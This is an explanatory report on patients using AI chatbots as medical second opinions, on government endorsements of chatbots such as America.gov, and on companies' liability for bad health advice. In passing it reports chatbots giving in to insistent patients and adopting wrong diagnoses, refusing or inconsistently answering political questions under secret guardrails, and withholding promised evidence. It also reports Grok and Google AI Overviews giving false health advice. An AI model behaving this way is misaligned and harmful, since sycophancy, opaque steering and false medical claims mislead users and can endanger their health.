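Consistency was more informative for a smaller model that reasoned step by step. Its consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% for all its answers. So there is some reason to doubt a chatbot that changes its answer when asked again, though a consistent answer may still be wrong.

A chatbot from another company is a better check, but not an independent one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

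Models from the same company made more similar errors, as we would expect if they share training data and methods. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the official answers could explain part of this, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Some of the rest could come from wrong options that are tempting to people as well as models. Still, Zöller and colleagues found that when both advisers were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were, so a doctor is a better check on a chatbot than another chatbot is.

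Asking several chatbots can still turn up possibilities that one of them missed. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the correct diagnosis among their top five in 59% of cases on average. Merging the lists of three models and keeping the top five raised this to 75%, and merging four raised it to 78%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. But a patient with several different answers still has to find out which one is right, and a vote among chatbots may favour an error that most of them share.

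### When the patient has to choose

Experiments on second opinions suggest that people don't handle disagreement well without help. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) asked participants to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw another person's judgement. In the first experiment, with 428 people, these second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject its advice when it was right. Accuracy did not change detectably, and people took longer when the second opinion often contradicted the AI.

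Disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Many of the second opinions were poor. The second advisers who agreed with the AI least did so on only 30% of reviews, so they can't have been right more than about 55% of the time. Anyone who knew that would have done well to ignore them, but participants were not told how good the second adviser was. Patients comparing a doctor with a chatbot often don't know how good the second opinion is either.

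In a second experiment with 516 people, being told that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made little difference. Two of the four groups that received second opinions were less accurate than people who had only the first AI's advice. In a third experiment, 336 people could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. The researchers could not randomly assign who would ask, so the people who did may have been more careful to begin with. Film reviews also offer no equivalent of getting a test, the option that matters most in medicine.

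A chatbot that disagrees with a doctor can harm the patient's relationship with that doctor, even if the doctor is right. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. When an AI disagreed with the doctor, people saw the doctor as lazier and felt more uncertain. If patients follow a correct treatment less carefully as a result, the second opinion has left them worse off.

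### What a chatbot can notice

The best argument for asking a chatbot is that it can read a whole record and compare every page, while a doctor with a short appointment may miss a line in an old scan report. If the chatbot points out that line, the patient can ask the doctor, "Did anyone follow up on this?" The doctor can then check, and the patient doesn't have to decide whose judgment is better.

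In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, researchers gave the records of 17 cancer patients to two small language models and compared the results with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on treatment. One model, Gemma 3, flagged a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had yet checked, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. One case in 17 is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the finding was real and easy to verify.

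In 16 of the 17 patients, Gemma 3 agreed with the board on whether treatment should aim for a cure, but counting such agreements would have missed its most useful contribution. Studies that judge a chatbot by how often it matches the experts have the same limitation. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT-4 matched a tumour board in 76% of 101 cases, while an independent specialist matched it in about 90%. If ChatGPT-4 had always matched the board, it would have added no new information, but disagreement helps only if some of it corrects mistakes. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* also found 76% agreement in 100 patients, and attributes the differences mainly to ChatGPT's failure to consider patients' individual circumstances, so many of those disagreements were probably the chatbot's errors.

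The trial by Everett and colleagues measured how a second opinion from an AI affected doctors' decisions. In it, 70 American physicians, mostly internal medicine specialists, worked on written cases based on real patients. One group answered with their usual resources, then consulted the AI and revised their answers. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion improved the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than the second-opinion group's revised score.

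The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so physicians did not add to its accuracy on these cases. But the second opinion helped the physicians far more often than it hurt them. Patients may gain less, because physicians can recognise a good suggestion and order the right test. The physicians also pasted in a complete case with examination findings and laboratory results, which few patients could write from memory. Patients who can download their records have an advantage here.

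### Taking the answer to the doctor

A patient can make up for some of this lack of expertise by bringing the chatbot's answer to a doctor, and most doctors seem to take it well. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor, 58% described a collaborative reaction, such as the doctor suggesting that they review the information together. Another 24% described a neutral reaction, 6% a dismissive one and 3% a defensive one. Patients who expected a bad reaction may not have mentioned the information to their doctor, so these figures could overstate how receptive doctors are.

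Doctors are divided about how patients' use of AI tools affects the doctor-patient relationship. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of 393 physicians, 56% agreed that the tools empower patients to make health decisions. About 41% thought the tools had a positive influence on the relationship, 29% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, one Korean psychiatrist described a patient who regularly summarised conversations with AI and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion, which made good use of a short appointment. Other patients checked their psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot. Agreement sometimes strengthened their trust, while disagreement could make them less willing to follow treatment. If those patients had told the chatbot what the psychiatrist advised, some of the extra trust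 came from the chatbot repeating that advice.

Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to show him the whole chat (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). He says AI answers go wrong when patients leave out context. A doctor who reads the whole chat can see whether the patient forgot to mention a medicine or asked a leading question, which the conclusion alone doesn't show.

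Chatbot answers can also waste time or cause worry. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a dentist says some patients arrive afraid they need extensive work because of a chatbot's comments on a photo of their teeth. The dentist can correct this in minutes, but someone too worried about the cost to make an appointment may never hear the correction.

A doctor's opinion is also more useful when it is independent of the chatbot's. In the CORA experiment, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a wrong one seemed to have good sources. A patient who starts an appointment with "ChatGPT thinks I have lupus" may steer the doctor in the same way. It is safer to describe the symptoms and hear what the doctor thinks before bringing up the chat.

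### Getting the most from the question

The same evidence suggests that a patient should first describe the case to a chatbot without the doctor's conclusion. The patient should start a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats turned off, and include the symptoms, their timing, past illnesses, medicines, test results and what the doctor found on examination. A letter or record may contain the diagnosis, so it is better to copy out the findings or remove the conclusion before uploading the document.

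The patient should start with an open question. "What could explain this, which causes would be dangerous, and what would tell them apart?" invites more information than "Could this be a strain?" Naheed Ali, a physician quoted by Tanatarova, suggests asking for a range of causes, warning signs and sources. The patient should keep the chatbot's first answer, because it is the only one the doctor's view has not influenced.

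The patient can then share the doctor's diagnosis and ask for the evidence for and against each possibility, and which question or test would best distinguish them. If the chatbot changes its answer, the patient should ask which fact made the difference. A change that follows a new blood result may be an improvement, but one that follows only the patient's objection is worth very little. The patient can also ask separately whether anything in the record still needs follow-up, which may reveal an omission even if the chatbot agrees with the diagnosis.

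Patients should also do this for some diagnoses they are happy with, particularly when a mistake would be serious. If the chatbot agrees without having seen the doctor's conclusion, they can be modestly more confident in the diagnosis. If it disagrees, the next step depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. When a doctor has arranged urgent tests, a chatbot's reassurance is a poor reason to cancel them. When the doctor has diagnosed a strained calf and the chatbot suggests a possible clot, the man can call the surgery the same day without deciding which of them is right, mention the flight and the swelling, and ask whether the doctor has ruled out a clot.

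## How public officials and governments recommend chatbots

Officials give the public conflicting advice about chatbots. The US health secretary has urged patients to use AI to check what their doctors tell them, while health officials in Malaysia, the Philippines and India have warned people not to diagnose themselves with it. The US government also runs a chatbot that answers questions about vaccines and passports. Such advice can change how much people trust chatbots in general, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are right.

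### Kennedy's claims

On 29 September 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US secretary of health and human services, told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a doctor with six minutes for a patient would have to read almost three pages a second to get through a thousand-page medical record, whereas AI can read all of it. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a critical reply from an advocacy group, adds that he wants Americans to have their full records on their phones and use AI to make sense of them.

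Kennedy also described a recent meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Kennedy, Altman said AI's medical advice was now so good that it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe "without at least checking AI". OpenAI makes ChatGPT, so Altman has a commercial interest in the idea.

The rest of Kennedy's argument was political. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, Perrone (2026) reports that Kennedy promised AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them fact-check their own medical advice. Kennedy said public officials would never again be able to dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder quotes Kennedy's example that if somebody says a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, or that you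 need it to protect your grandmother, AI may say that it doesn't.

Kennedy's department later described the idea more modestly. Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson, told Perrone that Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their health data, compare it with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors". This is close to what the research on second opinions supports, but it differs from the speech, which presented AI as a rival to the doctor.

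The department has been even more cautious with its own employees. When it gave them access to ChatGPT, Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill wrote that they should treat its answers as suggestions, check them for bias and verify them against original sources before making big decisions, according to R&D World. This is good advice for patients too, although they will usually find it harder to follow than a health department's staff do.

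### Sponsors, allies and doctors

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both offer chatbots for health questions, sponsored the summit, as did more than a dozen other companies with business pending before the government. Perrone reports that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many received speaking slots on panels with senior health officials. MAHA Center Inc., one of several private groups that Kennedy's associates run to promote his agenda, organised the summit.

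Some of Kennedy's allies objected to this more than doctors did. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who recently served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called the summit "classic pay-to-play" and complained that nobody represented the patients and physicians who had built the movement. Moms Across America, a group founded by a former Kennedy presidential campaign staffer, campaigns against the pollution, water use and electricity costs of data centres. Tony Lyons, who runs MAHA Center, replied that he was trying to build the biggest possible movement to get things done.

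Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard Law School, was surprised that a health secretary so suspicious of food companies did not see that AI companies' incentives might also diverge from the public good. AI companies helped pay for the event, so speakers there were unlikely to say that chatbots give bad advice. That doesn't make Kennedy's claims false, but it makes his endorsement weak evidence for them, because an endorsement is evidence about a product only if the person giving it might have withheld it.

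The trade publication Fierce Healthcare also reported a "physician backlash" (Landi, 2026), in a week when the consultancy McKinsey asserted that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Defend Public Health accused Kennedy of undermining patients' trust in their doctors, which makes it harder for either to speak openly. It argued that information is only one part of care, and that patients also want someone who knows them and can help them navigate the health system. The group accepts that AI has enormous potential. It cites a 2025 publication from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of Kennedy's own department, suggesting that AI should complement conversations between patients and clinicians rather than replace them.

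The American Academy of Family Physicians has focused on what happens when patients use chatbots by themselves. Its *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reviews the British trial by Bean and colleagues and concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking patients for facts they may not realize are relevant.

### Is a chatbot better informed than any doctor?

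Kennedy's claim is partly right. No doctor has read as much medical literature as a language model has processed in training, and leading models do better than physicians on some written cases. A patient who uploads a complete record is also less likely to leave out important facts, and a model may catch a finding deep in that record that a busy doctor would miss.

But a long record can still lack the fact that matters. Suppose the man with the sore calf has a thousand pages of medical notes on his phone, without the flight he took on Thursday or the swelling that began this morning. A doctor with six minutes can ask about both and look at the leg. The record also contains earlier doctors' mistakes, so a chatbot that relies on it may repeat a wrong diagnosis.

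More data can also give a chatbot more to misread. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reports that Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, gave ChatGPT Health his Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his cardiovascular health over the past decade from A to F. It gave him an F, but the grade changed when he uploaded the same data again. His doctor and the cardiologist Eric Topol both said that the chatbot was badly wrong and that Fowler was healthy. This is one man's experience with one product, but it shows that a chatbot can misjudge someone's heart health even with ten years of their data.

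The malpractice remark is about doctors, who are better placed than patients to use a second opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's opinion helped physicians far more often than it hurt them. This result is a good reason to give doctors access to AI, and perhaps to encourage them to use it on difficult cases, but it doesn't show that a doctor who treats an ordinary ear infection without AI has been negligent.

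Malpractice law generally judges a doctor by what competent colleagues would do, and many doctors still have doubts about AI. Defend Public Health cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of doctors called AI's accuracy and reliability a hurdle to using it in clinical care. It also argues that current models are not ready, technically or legally, to set the professional standard. A duty to check with AI could also do harm if doctors treated it as a formality, or if they gave up correct answers because the AI sounded better informed, as some physicians did in the dermatology experiment.

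### Does AI free people from the experts?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Kennedy has misunderstood the technology. He told Perrone that AI brings together the medical literature and case studies, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". He thinks Kennedy wants AI to repeat Kennedy's opinions, which good AI won't do. Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health. But he expects it to reinforce doctors' recommendations more often than the contrarian views Kennedy tends to favour.

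*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a small test that supports them. Testers from a behavioural economics centre at Emanuel's university posed as a hesitant parent. ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine and said two doses are 97% effective. It also said that the best evidence shows no link with autism and that no diet protects against measles the way the vaccine does. When the testers asked what they could tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help them prepare questions about their worries.

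ChatGPT did help with some requests that went against the medical consensus. When testers asked for a doctor near Philadelphia who would let a child go unvaccinated, it found a practice that welcomed unvaccinated children, but added that the practice would not necessarily sign exemptions. The testers also asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from ones that later research had contradicted, but it listed none. The vaccine does have rare side effects, such as seizures brought on by fever, which ChatGPT mentioned in another answer. A worried parent who asked for these papers and got none might reasonably conclude that the chatbot was hiding evidence.

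The test was informal and covered one chatbot, so it can't show how often others would answer the same way. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's prediction that AI will undercut public health advice on vaccines. For measles, the chatbot's answer matches that advice, and a vaccine that prevents 97% of cases also protects the people the child would otherwise infect. Kennedy's example works better for Covid-19 vaccines, which protect much better against severe illness than against infection. A chatbot that explained this difference would be correcting officials who had overstated the case, but it would be using medical researchers' findings.

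Emanuel's objection needs two qualifications. Models learn from forums, advertisements and old errors as well as from experts, and they can change their answers to agree with the person asking. Manoranjan and colleagues found that insistent patients could sometimes get models to adopt a wrong diagnosis, so people who want a chatbot to contradict their doctor may succeed if they push hard enough. They would gain some of the freedom from experts that Kennedy promised, but the answer they got would be wrong.

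The other qualification favours Kennedy. Even a chatbot that only repeats established medical knowledge can be a useful check on a particular doctor, who may be tired, out of date or unfamiliar with a rare disease. But it can't independently check that knowledge. If the medical profession as a whole is wrong about something, a model that learned from its journals will probably be wrong too, so their agreement adds little evidence. Kennedy's case is therefore stronger for checking an individual doctor's decisions than for checking the scientific consensus, which he most wants to challenge.

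### America.gov

The White House launched a chatbot, America.gov, on the same day that Kennedy told people they no longer need to trust officials. According to Gounder, it offers "simple answers only from official government sources". President Donald Trump presented it as a replacement for searching through tens of thousands of government websites and more than 10,000 forms.

Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led the development of Trump's new chatbot, using Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). For now it only answers questions. A version planned for early 2027 should also let people complete forms and applications, such as those for Medicare enrollment (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*).

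Within hours, people noticed that America.gov was contradicting the president. Trump had said that the US was requiring "72 jabs" for children. America.gov answered that the government did not require them, that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines cover several diseases with fewer injections. It also contradicted him on grocery prices, the cost of medicines and the 2020 election. Some of the answers then changed, and the table shows how America.gov answered two of the questions over the first two days.

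| When | Question | What America.gov did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down? | Said that official prices had not fallen sharply | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refused to answer | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Questions of this kind | Answered again | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9.15 am | Who won the 2020 election? | Refused, because it did not provide "political commentary" | Lotz |
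| 30 September | The same, from a colleague in Arkansas | Named Joe Biden | Lotz |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The same | Named Joe Biden | Lotz |

Legum concluded that the administration had censored the chatbot, which is possible but unproven. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it was unclear whether anyone had changed the settings. It also reports that on 30 September, America.gov refused a question about fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to give Americans accurate and reliable information.

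David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. Some questions may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers them varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and may show a user an old one. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the site's guardrails might also be steering its answers towards what the president or his party wants.

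Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because America.gov's instructions are secret. When Lotz asked about them, the chatbot said it could not share them, and the agency responsible did not immediately answer her questions about its guardrails. Private companies also keep many of their instructions secret, but people may take an answer from America.gov for their government's position, when it may depend on which of two commercial models handled the question.

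### When the official sources are in dispute

Limiting a chatbot to official sources works well for many of the questions people ask a government. If someone asks what a passport costs, the government's page is right almost by definition, because the government sets the fee. Official statistics are also a strong source. America.gov could contradict the president who launched it because its price figures came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had published them whether or not they suited him.

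Health is different, because whether a vaccine causes autism is a question of evidence, and an official page can get it wrong. America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC, so a change he makes to their advice can end up in the chatbot's answers. The model might then summarise its source accurately and still misinform the reader. Checking the citation wouldn't help, since the cited page would contain the same error.

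Many American doctors no longer accept those sources as reliable. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians say they can't direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some have started writing their own guidance. Doctors for America, in *DFA Warns Against the Erosion of Scientific Integrity at HHS*, objects to Kennedy's changes to the panel that makes national vaccine recommendations. The group says he has moved the panel's focus from how well vaccines work to their risks, which other federal bodies already monitor, and fears that this will play down vaccines' benefits.

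America.gov's rule excludes the paediatricians' guidance because it isn't a federal source, so a parent who asks the site about vaccines may get the federal position without learning that it is disputed. A general-purpose chatbot that searches the whole web could find both positions, but it might also find much worse material.

Early reports on America.gov's medical answers conflict. Paul Offit, a professor of paediatrics at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia quoted by Defend Public Health, says that it gives false and biased information about vaccines. However, its reply about the 72 injections fairly corrected an exaggerated claim. Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News' medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Official sources do not all agree, and older CDC documents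 may contradict newer ones, so an answer could depend on which page the search returns.

The dispute also affects the alternatives to a chatbot. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a study in which a few minutes with a chatbot raised people's intention to vaccinate by about as much as standard public health materials did. The chatbot's effect faded faster, and after 45 days more of those who had read the written materials intended to have their child vaccinated. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, pointed out that a short read of a CDC web page had held up at least as well as the chatbot. This gives officials a reason not to replace a good page with a chatbot, but that reason depends on the page's quality, and the paediatricians complain that the CDC's pages have got worse.

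### Realfood.gov

Months before America.gov, another federal website recommended a chatbot, with less control over what it said. In February 2026, realfood.gov, which promotes the administration's dietary advice, began sending visitors' nutrition questions to Grok, inviting people to "use Grok to get real answers about real food". IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that the wording changed to "Use AI" after the news outlet NextGov asked about the arrangement. The new wording was less informative, because visitors who know that Grok is answering can at least look up how accurate it is.

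The most ridiculed answer was a list of foods to insert into the rectum, in which firm, peeled bananas were the "gold standard". It probably misled few people, since someone who asks for such a list is unlikely to mistake the reply for federal dietary policy, though IBTimes UK took it as proof that the site had no safeguards. Grok also contradicted the guidelines the site was promoting when it answered ordinary nutrition questions. This is a more serious problem, even though the White House defended the arrangement. A visitor who asks how much protein to eat would expect a government website and the tool it recommends to agree. If they don't, the visitor has two answers that both seem official and no way to choose between them.

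The contradiction doesn't show whether the chatbot or the federal guidelines were wrong. Nutrition scientists dispute parts of the guidelines, and a general-purpose model's answers may reflect their views. Either way, people couldn't tell from the official name where an answer came from. At America.gov, commercial models summarise the government's documents, while realfood.gov sent people to a commercial model that could draw on any source.

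### Other governments

In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion" on policy. For example, he would ask what others had done or whether he should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

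Kristersson was describing his own habits, and he did not tell Swedes to do the same. He has civil servants who can check what he is told, and he was mostly asking for ideas, which do little harm if he discards the bad ones. A patient who asks whether a swollen leg is dangerous needs a correct answer and may have nobody to check it. Both uses can be called a "second opinion", so people who hear that a prime minister gets second opinions from chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that they can rely on chatbots in the same way for their health.

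Unlike Kennedy, officials in Malaysia, the Philippines and India warned against self-diagnosis. Their warnings fit the evidence that people struggle to pick the right diagnosis from a chatbot's list. But a warning can also cause harm if it leads someone to ignore a chatbot's correct advice to go to hospital. That risk is greatest where doctors are scarce. Telling people not to let a chatbot talk them out of seeing a doctor would prevent most of the dangerous mistakes and keep much of the benefit.

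The World Health Organization has taken a middle position. In its January 2024 guidance on large AI models, it lists patients investigating their own symptoms among the possible uses in health care. It also warns that the models can produce false or incomplete statements, and that people may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. Today's models have much more medical knowledge than those available then, but people's tendency to overlook errors has probably changed much less.

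### What an official label does to trust

Experiments on labels suggest that a government's endorsement could increase reliance on chatbots, though none of those described so far tested a government's name. Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to an adviser who sounds expert, and Shekar and colleagues found that people trust accurate AI answers more when they appear under a doctor's name. A federal web address may work similarly, since people can reasonably assume someone in the government has checked what appears there.

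The problem is that the same official label appears on every answer. Suppose a person disagrees with a chatbot on 100 two-option questions and follows it half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Now suppose the label raises that share to 80%.

| | Person's right answers if the chatbot is right on 70 of the 100 | Person's right answers if the chatbot is right on 40 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the label (follows 50%) | 50 | 50 |
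| With the label (follows 80%) | 62 | 44 |

The label raises the share of good advice that people accept (RAIR) and lowers the share of bad advice that they resist (RSR), so it helps in the first case and harms in the second. It doesn't make people better at spotting mistakes in either case. One website can produce both results if it is reliable on passport fees and unreliable on vaccines, because people who learn to trust it on fees will also trust it on vaccines.

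An endorsement may also affect people differently. Someone who admires Kennedy and distrusts doctors may follow a chatbot more readily after his speech, while someone who distrusts Kennedy may become more suspicious of chatbots and reject good advice about a vaccine partly because he recommended the source. An official label might reduce the suspicion of AI advice that Reis and colleagues found, or increase it among people who dislike the current government.

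Researchers could easily measure the effect by showing people the same mixture of right and wrong health answers and randomly assigning them to see a government's name, a company's name or no name. They would ask for each person's own answer first and record how much that person trusts the government. Another group could watch a clip of Kennedy's speech before starting. If the label raised RAIR and lowered RSR by a similar amount, it would have made people more trusting without making them more selective. The experiment should also include questions on which official advice is disputed, with independent specialists rather than the agencies deciding which answers are right.

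## How companies present chatbots as advisers, and who is liable for errors

Chatbot companies invite people to ask about their health, but tell them in the terms of use not to use the answers for diagnosis or treatment. It is unsettled how far those terms protect a company when someone follows a bad answer, though two lawsuits against OpenAI may help clarify this. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, says ChatGPT persuaded him to stay at home before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, say ChatGPT helped her stop taking the medicine that controlled her seizures. Nobody has yet proved either claim in court.

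### What OpenAI offers and what it rules out

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week. ChatGPT Health gives them a separate space for these conversations. Users can link apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, and those in the US can also connect their medical records through a company called b.well. ChatGPT then draws on their lab results, visit summaries and activity data when it answers. OpenAI keeps this information out of users' other chats and does not train its foundation models on Health conversations. But ChatGPT may use something from an ordinary chat, such as a recent house move, in a health answer.

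OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT Health to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diets and compare insurance. It also states that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and should support medical care, not replace it. Explaining a cholesterol result is consistent with that statement. Suggesting ways to relieve symptoms is harder to reconcile with it, yet OpenAI's marketing material showed people asking for this, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*. If the man with the sore calf asks how to ease the ache and ChatGPT recommends ice for a strained muscle, it has given him both a diagnosis and a treatment.

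As evidence of safety, OpenAI mostly describes how it developed the product. More than 260 physicians commented on model answers over 600,000 times in two years. OpenAI also tests the model on HealthBench, its own set of health conversations, using marking criteria written by physicians. The criteria reward clear answers and appropriate advice to see a doctor, so HealthBench is probably a better guide than exam questions. But the launch page has no scores, no rate of missed emergencies and no trial with members of the public. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, most of the lost accuracy came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition, and grading a chatbot's answers cannot detect such failures.

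OpenAI's general warning is much shorter. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which sets out Winters's case, quotes it as: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The same warning applies to answers about recipes, election results and swollen legs, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. News answers often name publishers and link to them, but the EBU and BBC found that the links sometimes led to pages that did not support the text.

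The complaint also says that OpenAI changed its usage policies on 29 October 2025 to bar people from using ChatGPT to get personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Ten weeks later, OpenAI launched a product that connects to people's medical records to make health answers more relevant to them. A company can try to distinguish personalised information from personalised advice, but few users will know which one they are asking for.

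### Google's answers in search

People have to open ChatGPT to get its advice, but Google's AI Overviews appear at the top of ordinary search results. In January 2026, The Guardian's investigation *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) found that some of these summaries gave false and misleading health information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty foods. Doctors normally recommend the reverse, and specialists quoted in Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) said that following the summary could make patients more likely to die.

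Google had called its AI health summaries "helpful" and "reliable". *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the company removed some of them after the investigation. In one case, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming", Google gave false information about liver function tests that could falsely reassure someone with serious liver disease. That person may have no reason to look further, while a cancer patient who reads the wrong dietary advice may at least have a dietitian to ask.

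The investigation collected examples, so it doesn't show how often AI Overviews are wrong about health. Removing a summary for one search also doesn't fix the system that produced it, which may make the same mistake when someone words the question differently. But Google can at least correct a search page for everyone who sees it later, which no company can do for a chatbot's private replies.

### Product, publisher, device or practitioner

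American law has very different rules for faulty ladders, books with errors, unapproved heart monitors and unlicensed doctors, and a general-purpose chatbot resembles each of them in some way.

Calling a chatbot a product helps injured people most, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a suit in which the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, made product liability claims against OpenAI. Winters and Wan's parents have since made similar claims about medical advice.

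Publishers have much more protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher and lost. A federal appeals court held that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. But the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides could dispute whether ChatGPT is more like the encyclopedia or the charts.

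In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. Her ruling does not bind the California state courts that will hear Winters and Wan. It is also still difficult to separate claims about a chatbot's design from claims about the ideas it expresses, because its bad advice is both an idea and a result of how a company designed it.

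Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly, since a chatbot generates new text instead of displaying somebody else's.

Unlike a book, a chatbot can ask about someone's symptoms and tailor its answer to them, as a doctor would. State laws forbid practising medicine without a licence, and plaintiffs now accuse OpenAI of breaking them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers the case of Samuel Nelson, a college student whose family says ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom on the day of his overdose. Legislators wrote licensing laws with people in mind, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI practises medicine when its software gives advice that no employee has read.

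ChatGPT Health could strengthen the accusation of unlicensed practice, because connected records make its advice more personal. The records may also make the advice more accurate, since missing facts cause many bad answers. If courts treated personalisation itself as evidence of unlicensed practice, companies would have a reason to give vaguer, less useful answers.

### Why a disclaimer may not settle it

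Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. Federal law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can judge that intent from a company's advertising as well as its labels. A statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment therefore helps OpenAI argue that the product is not a medical device.

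Product liability law covers foreseeable use as well as intended use. A chair manufacturer should expect people to stand on its chairs, even if a label tells them not to. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee people asking ChatGPT about symptoms, because it has announced how many do so each week. A disclaimer could therefore satisfy the FDA but still not protect the company in a jury trial.

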